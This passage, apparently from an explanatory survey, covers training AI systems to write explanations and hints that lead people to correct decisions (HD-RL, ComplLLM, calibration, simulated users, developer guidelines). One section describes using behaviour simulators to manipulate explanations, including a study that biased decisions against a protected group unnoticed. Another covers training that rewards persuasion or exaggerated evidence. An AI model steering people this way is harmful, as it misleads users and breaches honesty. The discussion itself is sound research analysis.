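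Wen and colleagues defended their design in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, replying that popular training software often shortens texts and that people with little time can't check long articles either. The first point is weak because a developer who noticed the problem would fix it. The second is stronger. A reward model that can check an answer against the story can reward accuracy, while one that can't has only the argument to go on. An engineer who rates opaque advice also has only the argument to go on. The figures in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does, but a fair warning about ratings from people who can't check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

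Ratings can also favour the less useful of two honest explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a pictured meal. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave its answer with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of meals it considered similar. Most of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the list, trusted it more and found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the pictures. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either.

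In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. This time most people preferred the pictures, and participants predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. A developer who tested explanations this way would have missed the difference in how they affected people's own decisions.

### Rewarding the right decision

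The alternative is to reward an explanation when the person who reads it decides correctly. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on a team's expected utility, but they used a formula in place of the person. Prover-verifier games use a small model instead. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the decisions of real people, in a method called HD-RL.

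The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short post. The researchers took 2,260 posts that people had written on Reddit before ChatGPT's release. A language model summarised each post and wrote a new one from the summary, so the researchers knew which of the 4,520 texts were written by AI. They used 60% of the texts to collect decisions, 25% to train the model that writes explanations, and 15% for a final trial.

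The explanations were short lists of hints, such as "Look for em dashes", and never stated a verdict. The method has four steps:

1. Collect decisions. Three commercial language models wrote hints for each text, and the researchers kept the two sets that differed most. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts with these hints.
2. Train a simulator of the human response. It takes a text and its hints and predicts the probability that a person will answer "AI".
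3. Reward good hints. The model in training writes eight sets of hints for a text. The simulator predicts how likely a person is to decide correctly with each set, and training makes the model more likely to write hints like those that score above the average of the eight.
4. Penalise drift and length, so that the hints stay normal and short.

The volunteers in the first step were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 61.2% of the texts written by people and 41.2% of those written by AI.

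The simulator is small because 21,000 decisions are few for training a large model. An existing language model, left unchanged, converts each text and its hints into 5,120 numbers, and five small neural networks make predictions from those numbers. On new texts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. A version given only the texts was right on 60.8%, so the hints affected what people decided.

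Shu and colleagues calculated that the simulator could score at most 72.9%, because people who saw the same text and hints often disagreed. But they based this limit on about four decisions per set of hints. Four people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time on average, so the limit is a poor guide to how good the simulator is.

### How the reward works

If q is the predicted chance of a right decision, the model tries to maximise

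1 + log q − 0.04 × drift − 0.001 × length

where 1 + log q can't fall below −5. *Drift* measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's. Without this penalty, the model might find strange wording that scores well with the simulator but doesn't help a real person. Length is counted in tokens. Hints of 200 tokens lose 0.2, slightly more than they would gain by raising q from 50% to 60%.

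Because of the logarithm, the reward rises most when hints help people who would otherwise almost always be wrong. Raising q from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.18, although both changes produce ten more right decisions per hundred. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing their reward with one that uses q itself.

The choice matters most when the model is unsure. Suppose it can tell only that 70% of texts of a certain kind come from an AI. If its hints lead everyone to answer "AI", 70% of the decisions are right. But the average of log q is highest when only 70% of people answer "AI", and then the share of right decisions is

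0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A developer who wants as many right decisions as possible should therefore try rewarding q directly.

### The trial with new people

For the trial, 693 new people made 7,455 decisions about 678 texts that had played no part in training. Shu and colleagues assigned each person at random to hints from one of four models. All four started as the same openly available model, Qwen 3.6, but their training rewarded different things. The table gives people's estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between texts and between participants:

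| What the training rewarded | All texts | Texts by people | Texts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by simulated people, based on real decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Right decisions by simulated people, based on a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| A right verdict from the model itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that a language model preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

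HD-RL beat the best alternative by 8.6 percentage points, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It was also the only method with which people recognised more than half of the AI's texts.

The third row is a clear example of an accurate advisor whose hints didn't make people similarly accurate. By the end of training, the model's own verdicts were right on 85.7% of test texts, but people who read its hints did little better than chance. The training rewarded the verdict and required only that the hints come before it.

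The last row suffers from a bias in the language model that chose between hints. Even when an AI had written the text, 83.6% of the hints the model preferred pointed to signs of human writing, such as informal language.

The trial had no group that worked without hints, so it doesn't show how much even the best hints add to a person's own judgment. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and they learned the right answer after every decision, while an engineer usually has to wait months to learn it.

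### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

Collecting 21,263 decisions is expensive, and a plant with one engineer could never do it alone. Having a language model play the engineer instead can mislead a developer if the model is already better at the task than people are. In the second row of the table, Qwen 3.6 played a participant and was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for real people. It could already recognise much of the AI writing, so its decisions couldn't show which hints would help a person who didn't recognise it.

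Other researchers are working on more realistic simulators, partly to train assistants. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator when a language model cannot easily distinguish its messages from the real user's. *MIMESIS* (2026) notes that ordinary chat logs record what users write but generally not why, so its simulator also learns from conversations in which users reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the replies.

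Knowing those reactions could help a developer find which part of an explanation an engineer misunderstood. But a simulator can produce text exactly like an engineer's and still use information about pumps that she doesn't have. Before using a simulator in training, a developer should check that it makes the same wrong decisions as real engineers, about as often.

### Whether a plain verdict would have been better

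Qwen 3.6 was right 76.4% of the time, while people with the best hints were right 63.7%. Just telling them the model's answer might have been better.

That depends on the follow rate. Suppose people had followed a plain verdict in a share f of cases and otherwise been right 51.3% of the time, as in the first stage. Their accuracy would have been

0.764 × f + 0.513 × (1 − f)

This exceeds 63.7% if the follow rate f is above about 49%. With the model whose verdicts were right 85.7% of the time, a follow rate of 36% would have been enough. These figures are rough because they combine results from different texts and different people, and because Qwen 3.6 had hints when it made its decisions. But the break-even rates are low enough that the trial should have included a group that saw verdicts.

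Shu and colleagues withheld verdicts so that people would examine the text instead of adopting the AI's answer. Yet a hint can imply a verdict. "Look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author, while "Look for informal emotive language" suggests a human one, and both could describe the same sentence. In the first stage, people recognised 65.3% of the AI's texts when the hints pointed to signs of AI writing, but only 37.3% when they pointed to signs of human writing.

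HD-RL may therefore have taught the model partly to hint at its answer more clearly. One hint for an AI-written text was to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers", and one for a human-written text was to look for "grammatical awkwardness". If people just follow the suggested answer, they will also follow it when it is wrong. A developer could test this by showing people the hints without the text and asking which answer they suggest. The hints help people check the answer only if people who also see the text often reject wrong suggestions.

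### Pointing out what a recommendation leaves out

One experiment compared hints with plain verdicts. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find facts that add to a recommendation the person already has. For example, if a recommendation about a pump is based on the motor's current, the model might search the maintenance log for anything that should change the recommendation.

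The value of a fact is the increase in the best accuracy anyone could reach:

value = best accuracy with the recommendation and the fact − best accuracy with the recommendation alone

Suppose 80% of the pumps that the advisor wants to replace are worn, so someone who always follows the advice is right 80% of the time. A tenth of these pumps have a recent flowmeter change in their logs, and only 30% of that tenth are worn. Someone who keeps those pumps and replaces the others is right 84% of the time, so knowing about the flowmeter change raises accuracy by four percentage points. Knowing about another sign of wear doesn't raise accuracy if it never changes the best decision, however relevant it sounds.

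To train the model, Guo and colleagues first had a language model list the facts in each document, then estimated from past cases how the facts and the recommendation together predict the outcome. The model's reward is proportional to how much the facts it picks improve the best decision. It gets no reward for a fact that isn't in the document. If there is nothing useful to add, it gets the full reward for giving no facts.

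In a test of the result, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Everyone saw a label from one group of human annotators, and the right answer was the majority verdict of all annotators.

| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Facts chosen without regard to the existing label | 48.0% |
| A plain verdict from an AI | 48.2% |
| Facts chosen to complement the existing label (ComplLLM) | 60.9% |

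The plain verdict was in theory the most informative of these aids, but it didn't help. In the full data set, even the label that everyone saw was right 84.7% of the time. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, people would have done far better by copying that label. So we can't assume that people in the HD-RL trial would have followed a plain verdict half of the time. But the participants saw only a bare label, and they might have treated a verdict with a good record differently.

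ComplLLM doesn't need a simulator of human decisions, because its reward is calculated as if people make the best use of each fact. It therefore takes fewer resources to train and can't learn to exploit people's habits. However, it may pick facts that people don't know how to use. It also ignores facts that appear too rarely in past cases for their value to be estimated, and a fact about a new flowmeter could easily be one of them. A cardiologist who reviewed the system's output for a few patients found that it had missed one patient's history of heart problems.

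### Training confidence on readers' forecasts

The engineer also needs to know how likely a failure is. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to state its confidence so that readers can make *calibrated* forecasts, where, for example, the things they consider 90% likely happen 90% of the time.

In the first stage of training, the model writes many answers to the same request, and a second model combines them into one paragraph. If 90% of the answers name the same band, the paragraph might name it with 90% confidence. The first model then learns to write such paragraphs directly. In the second stage, a reader sees a paragraph and assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The first model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the true answer. To save money, a trained network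 takes the place of a human reader.

With this reward, the advisor does best on average by being honest. Suppose a pump has a 90% chance of failing, and the engineer believes whatever number the advisor gives. The average reward is −0.33 if the advisor says 90%, −0.47 if it says 99%, and −0.44 if it says 70%. The logarithm suits this task because a forecast should reflect uncertainty. In HD-RL, however, it can split people between two answers when all of them should choose the likelier one.

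Band and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model. Readers' forecasts were about as accurate as with a model trained only to state correct facts, and much better calibrated. This held for human readers too, although the training had used only a simulated reader. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over from trivia to science questions.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because an advisor that was right 92% of the time and always said "92%" would be calibrated but couldn't tell the engineer which pumps to inspect. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that their model used a wide range of confidence levels. But they told the human readers to ignore their own knowledge, so the experiment shows only that the readers understood the stated confidence. It doesn't show whether they could combine it well with what they already knew.

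### A simulator can also teach steering

A model that predicts how people respond to explanations can be used to lead them to any answer. In HD-RL, the simulator predicts how likely a person is to choose each answer, and the reward depends on the predicted chance that they choose the right one. If a pump manufacturer instead rewarded the chance that they choose "replace", training with the same simulator would produce explanations that persuade people to replace their pumps.

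In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained models of how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards chosen decisions. When they pushed towards good decisions, the human-AI teams did significantly better on most tasks. They could also use altered explanations to make people's decisions more biased against a protected group. People generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations, so the plant can't count on its engineer to notice either. The plant should ask the supplier what the training rewarded and test the advisor on cases where the supplier's interests differ from its own.

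Rewarding true outcomes removes the direct incentive to sell pumps or to defend wrong answers. It still leaves three problems.

The first is that training rewards persuasion when the advisor is usually right. In the earlier example, the engineer caught fewer wrong answers with the fluent paragraph than with the answer alone, but team accuracy still rose, so a reward for right decisions would favour the paragraph. A developer can prevent this by giving equal weight to cases of right and wrong advice. The score is then the average of the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she rejects. Both the paragraph and the answer alone score 59%, and the trend chart scores 68%.

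Another problem is that a false explanation can lead to the right decision. HD-RL's reward doesn't depend on whether the features named in a hint are in the text. An advisor trained this way might exaggerate a vibration reading because engineers respond to vibration. A developer can give no reward for false statements, as ComplLLM does for facts that aren't in the document. But a true statement may not be the advisor's actual reason, so this wouldn't be enough for a loan applicant who is entitled to that reason.

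Finally, the recorded outcomes may be misleading. A reward based on the pneumonia records would train explanations that persuade doctors to send asthma patients home. The developer of the pump advisor would have to leave out any replaced pump that mechanics had not opened.

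## Training and testing the judgment of which advice to give

Training an assistant to write better explanations doesn't teach it whether a particular engineer needs an answer with checkable reasons or a bare answer with a good track record. Developers of general-purpose assistants try to teach such choices partly through written guidelines for their models' behavior.

### What developers' guidelines ask for

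In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues accept that people rely on doctors and encyclopedias they can't check, as long as their trust depends on how reliable the source is. They also want Claude to help people see more truly "by their own lights", and they expect Claude will sometimes have to balance this against more straightforward help. The first point supports giving the engineer the accurate answer with its record, while the second supports giving her readings she can judge for herself.

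Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. By that test, an advisor can give just the answer to an engineer who only wants the pump to run, but should give reasons to one who is learning the job.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* has a similar aim, that models should help users make their own best decisions. The *Model Spec* itself (2025) ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't depend on whether the reader could tell that an answer was wrong, so a mistaken "replace" ranks the same with or without an oil test that would expose the mistake. A model trained only on this ranking would learn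 to prefer the accurate advisor's answers.

OpenAI also wants the assistant to express uncertainty whenever the uncertainty should affect what the user does, but to use everyday language and give percentages only when asked. The plant should ask for percentages, because the engineer needs to know whether the chance of failure is above 9%.

OpenAI's closest rule on trading accuracy for checkable reasons applies to sensitive or important subjects such as law, medicine and finance, where the assistant should inform the user without giving a definitive verdict. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. Replying only "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. An acceptable reply names the condition as a typical cause, explains how a sudden drop in blood pressure causes the dizziness, and says when to see a doctor. But the rule applies by subject and doesn't account for how reliable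 the assistant is or what the user can check.

These provisions date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the text on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removing outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning training, so developers should check the current wording.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI used to tell models to show their work before answering hard calculations, to make up for the models' limited ability. Newer models don't need this instruction because they learn to work through the steps during reinforcement learning. But a model that does so in a hidden chain of thought can be just as accurate as one that shows its work, and the reader can't check its reasoning.

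Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guidance on honesty, uncertainty and reliance states how much accuracy an assistant should give up for reasons a person can check. But both companies rule out quietly presenting the less likely answer as the best one when the assistant has both answers. Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes, with the confidence it actually has. OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold something that would materially change the user's understanding. The assistant can put the checkable readings first, but it has to tell the engineer that the more accurate model gives a different answer.

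### From written principles to training

A principle affects a model only if developers turn it into something the model can learn from. Suppose the principle is that an assistant should give a bare answer only to someone who has good reason to trust it.

A developer can have a model write training examples. The model reads the principle and invents conversations in which the principle matters, such as one where an engineer asks about an unfamiliar type of pump. It then tries to write a suitable reply to each. The developer discards the poor replies and trains the next model to imitate the rest.

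Rankings can train a model to make finer distinctions. The model writes two replies to the same engineer, and a second model, given the principle, picks the better one. Many of these choices train a reward model, which then scores new replies during reinforcement learning. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, called "constitutional AI", in 2022. The method's weakness here is that the rankings record what a language model predicts will help. In the HD-RL trial, people did worst with the hints that a language model had preferred.

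A developer can also train a model to reason about the rules before it answers. OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall the relevant rules in its chain of thought and work out how they apply. When advising on the pump, the model might recall the principle about trust, notice that the engineer has rejected most of its recent answers, and decide to show her the readings.

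OpenAI also writes "decision rubrics", which list what a model should weigh when no single rule settles a case. Under its rubric on side effects, for example, a model should prefer actions that are reversible and in proportion to the goal, and weigh this against finishing the task quickly. A rubric for choosing advice could list how often the person follows answers given without reasons, how easily they can check reasons, how much harm a mistake would do, how soon anyone learns the outcome, and who is entitled to an explanation.

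### Whether the principles carry over

A developer can't write an example for every decision, so the model has to apply what it learned about pumps and loans to cases it has never seen. Askell and colleagues expect judgment and a few well-understood rules to carry over better than unexplained rules. They suggest that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that isn't in the person's interest, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. They present this as their current understanding and give no figures for it. A pump advisor trained to attach reasons to every answer, whether or not anyone could use them, might similarly learn to look thorough instead of being useful.

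A model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this but doesn't completely solve it.

The most relevant figures come from *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), for which Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of OpenAI's guidelines. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the guidelines and a short note on what the clause required. A reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

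Newer models evidently follow the written text more closely, although some of the rise in scores may come from grading older models against rules written after their training. The model with the highest score was also the grader, and it may have scored replies like its own too highly.

The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. The conversations were simple and everyday, and each tested one clause, while the choice of advice for a pump may depend on several. If a model followed each of three clauses 87% of the time and its lapses on each were independent, it would follow all three 66% of the time.

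A developer also can't find out what a model will do by asking it to state the principle, so the test has to record which advice the model gives. In the experiment by Bo, Mok and Anderson, language models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, then bet more often on the algorithms.

### Training cases that differ in one detail

If every training case about hurricanes calls for a bare forecast and every case about loans calls for reasons, a model can get them all right by learning to recognise the subject. It will then have no basis for deciding which kind of advice to give on a new subject, such as a pump. A developer can prevent this by including pairs of cases that differ in only one detail.

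OpenAI already uses a related method in its guidelines, which show an acceptable and an unacceptable reply to the same request, often one near an important boundary. For choosing advice, the developer should change the situation as well, so that the reply that was right in one case is wrong in the other:

| What changes | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| How often she follows opaque advice | 60% of the time: give checkable advice | 95% of the time: give opaque advice |
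| Her skill at checking | She notices half of the mistakes: give checkable advice | She notices a quarter: give opaque advice |
| Stakes | A breakdown costs as much as a needless replacement: give checkable advice | A breakdown costs ten times as much: give opaque advice |
| Feedback | Mechanics open every pump they remove: give the accurate answer and its record | Nobody opens the old pumps: give readings she can repeat |
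| Duty to justify | Nobody is entitled to reasons: give whichever advice leads to better decisions | An insurer is entitled to the factors behind the advice: give the actual factors |
| Her tone | She asks politely: give checkable advice | She asks curtly: give checkable advice |

The answers in the first two rows come from the pump calculation. In the second row, the engineer follows opaque advice 85% of the time in both cases, so the team is right 88.7% of the time. With checkable advice, the team is right 89.6% of the time if she notices half of the mistakes and 87.2% if she notices a quarter. The row on stakes is based on the earlier example's assumption that checkable advice leads to fewer mistakes overall but more breakdowns.

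The last row matters because a model trained only on pairs with different answers might learn to change its answer whenever any detail changes. The developer needs many pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the engineer's name or the brand of the pump. Some cases should also change two details that favor different answers. For example, an engineer might rarely follow answers given without reasons but also be poor at spotting mistakes, and the model then has to weigh one against the other.

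### Scoring choices by the accuracy they lose

The obvious way to test the assistant is to count how often it picks the better kind of advice. But some wrong choices do much more harm than others. A better score is the team accuracy that each choice loses:

loss = team accuracy with the better kind of advice − team accuracy with the kind the assistant chose

Suppose the test involves two equally skilled engineers, one who follows opaque advice 60% of the time and one who always follows it. In the pump calculation, checkable advice was better for the first engineer and opaque advice was better for the second.

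| Policy | Loss, follows 60% of the time | Loss, always follows | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give checkable advice | 0 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Always give opaque advice | 6.4 points | 0 | 3.2 points |
| Choose correctly for each engineer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both fixed policies are right half of the time, so they would score equally if we counted correct choices. A worse assistant can also score higher on this count. If assistant A chooses wrongly in 30% of cases for the engineer who often ignores bare answers, and never for the engineer who always follows them, it is right 85% of the time and loses 0.96 points on average. If assistant B chooses wrongly in 40% of cases for the engineer who always follows bare answers, and never for the other, it is right 80% of the time but loses 0.48 points on average.

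If the assistant doesn't know which engineer it is advising, it should give opaque advice only if it is at least 73% sure that she always follows advice. Below that, the risk of losing 6.4 points outweighs the chance of saving 2.4.

A developer could run the test as follows:

1. Choose several kinds of decision with known outcomes, and leave at least one kind, such as diagnosing crop diseases, out of training entirely.
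2. Give people opaque advice on some cases and checkable advice on others, chosen at random, and measure team accuracy with each for different groups of people.
3. Describe each situation to the assistant, including only what it would know in normal use, and record which advice it gives.
4. Use half of the human decisions to work out which advice is better and the other half to calculate the loss. If the same decisions serve both purposes, whichever kind of advice was lucky will look better than it is.
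5. Compare the assistant's average loss with that of the best fixed policy. In the example, an assistant that loses more than 1.2 points has made things worse by trying to choose.
6. Count failures to give legally required reasons separately.

The second step is expensive when the two kinds of advice are almost equally good. The developer needs about 450 decisions with each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6.4-point difference. They need almost 19,000 with each kind to detect the 0.9-point difference in the case where the engineer follows 85% of opaque answers and notices half of the mistakes. A wrong choice in that case loses only 0.9 points, so the developer can leave out such close cases and spend the money on cases where a wrong choice would lose more.

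Guo and Wolfe warn against taking their overall percentages too seriously, because they didn't weight the tests by importance or by how often such cases come up. The loss score automatically weights each choice by its importance, but the developer still has to include each kind of person and decision about as often as they will come up in use.

### Whether simulated users can take the test

Even 450 decisions are a lot to collect for every kind of person and every kind of advice. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models could take people's place. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies of explanations and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

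The study closest to the pump case was about relying on an AI's advice. In the original experiment, people classified records of individuals from a standard data set. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came with two similar past cases, less accurate with no AI, and least accurate when the advice came with the features that had influenced it. The 14 models had an average correlation of 0.67 with this order.

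That figure is less impressive than it sounds. With three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 means that a model swapped two neighbouring conditions, as nine of the 14 models did. Only four reproduced the human order exactly, and one had a tie. For six models, the range of plausible correlations extended below zero. But a model that guessed would score at least 0.5 half of the time, and all 14 did, so their answers probably contain some information about people.

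On a second task, text classification, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only slightly, so Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. Shu and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model as the reader of their hints.

Kenny and colleagues compare the models to two badly adjusted thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. More precisely, a simulated user is certain to put two kinds of advice in the right order if

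difference between its errors for the two < true difference between the two

The pump figures show how this can fail. Suppose a simulated engineer follows opaque advice exactly as often as the real one but notices every mistake in checkable advice, while the real one notices half. With checkable advice, the simulated team is then 94.5% accurate and the real team 89.6%. If the engineer follows opaque advice 60% of the time, checkable advice is still correctly ranked first, because opaque advice gives only 83.2%. But if the engineer always follows opaque advice, it gives 92%, which is better than the real team does with checkable advice, yet checkable advice still comes out ahead in the simulation.

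Even when the order is right, the size of the difference may be wrong. In the first of these simulations, the loss from giving opaque advice appears to be 11.3 points when it is actually 6.4. A test scored by accuracy lost depends on the size of the difference, but Kenny and colleagues designed their comparison to test only the order.

Running the simulation more often doesn't solve this, because it makes a model more consistent with itself but not with people. With 100 simulated responses, the models reproduced on average 93.4% of the pairwise orderings from their own full results, and with 300 they reproduced 96.7%.

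Kenny and colleagues don't expect simulations to replace testing on people. A developer with twenty ways of presenting a vibration chart could use several models to discard the least promising, then try the rest on engineers. The final test should measure losses from real decisions.

### Whether the assistant should guess what a person can handle

An assistant that chooses advice this way has to guess how the engineer will react to it. One objection is that this is paternalistic, meaning it interferes with her choices for her own good. She asked only whether to replace a pump, but the assistant is also judging her ability to cope with the answer. The guess may also rest on a stereotype, such as that new technicians need simple instructions. Acting on that guess could even make it true, because technicians who only ever get instructions have little chance to learn how to check them.

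Developers share this worry. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. OpenAI wants its assistant to mention a concern briefly and, once the user understands it, respect their decision.

But an advisor can't avoid guessing about the person, because every answer puts something first and leaves something out. An advisor that gives everyone the same answer is assuming that everyone is alike. In the example with two engineers, the better fixed policy loses 1.2 points on average. The objection applies much more strongly to hiding an answer from the engineer than to deciding what she sees first.

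The assistant can also ask her. OpenAI wants it to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to attempt an answer while saying what information would improve it. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a patient with a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to succeed, so Claude may need to find out gently what the patient wants to know. If one question revealed which of the two engineers the assistant was advising, there would be 1.2 fewer mistakes per 100 pumps than if it always gave checkable advice, and it wouldn't have to ask again for every pump.

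The engineer can't answer every question reliably, though. She knows whether she has ten minutes or a day, whether a contractor has replaced the flowmeter, and whether the manager will want reasons. She may not know how often she rejects good advice or misses mistakes. The assistant can estimate these from her past decisions instead, provided that it tells her what it is doing:

> On the last 33 pumps where we disagreed, you kept your own answer 22 times, so I've started with the readings you can check. I can show only my recommendation from now on if you prefer.

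The engineer can correct or overrule this guess. Askell and colleagues consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or if the person would be upset to find out. An assistant would probably fail that test if it silently gave the engineer a less accurate answer because it expected her to ignore the better one.

Offering both answers also respects the engineer's choice, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. If she picks each advisor's answer half the time when they disagree, she gets only 5 of every 10 such pumps right, fewer than the 7 she would get alone. The assistant should therefore show each advisor's record beside its answer, as in the earlier example.

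How much her preference should count also depends on whose decision it is. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. A patient deciding on their own treatment can ask for only a recommendation and get it. But if other people work beside the pump, the plant can reasonably require the engineer to take a reading before she acts on any answer, even if she would rather not.
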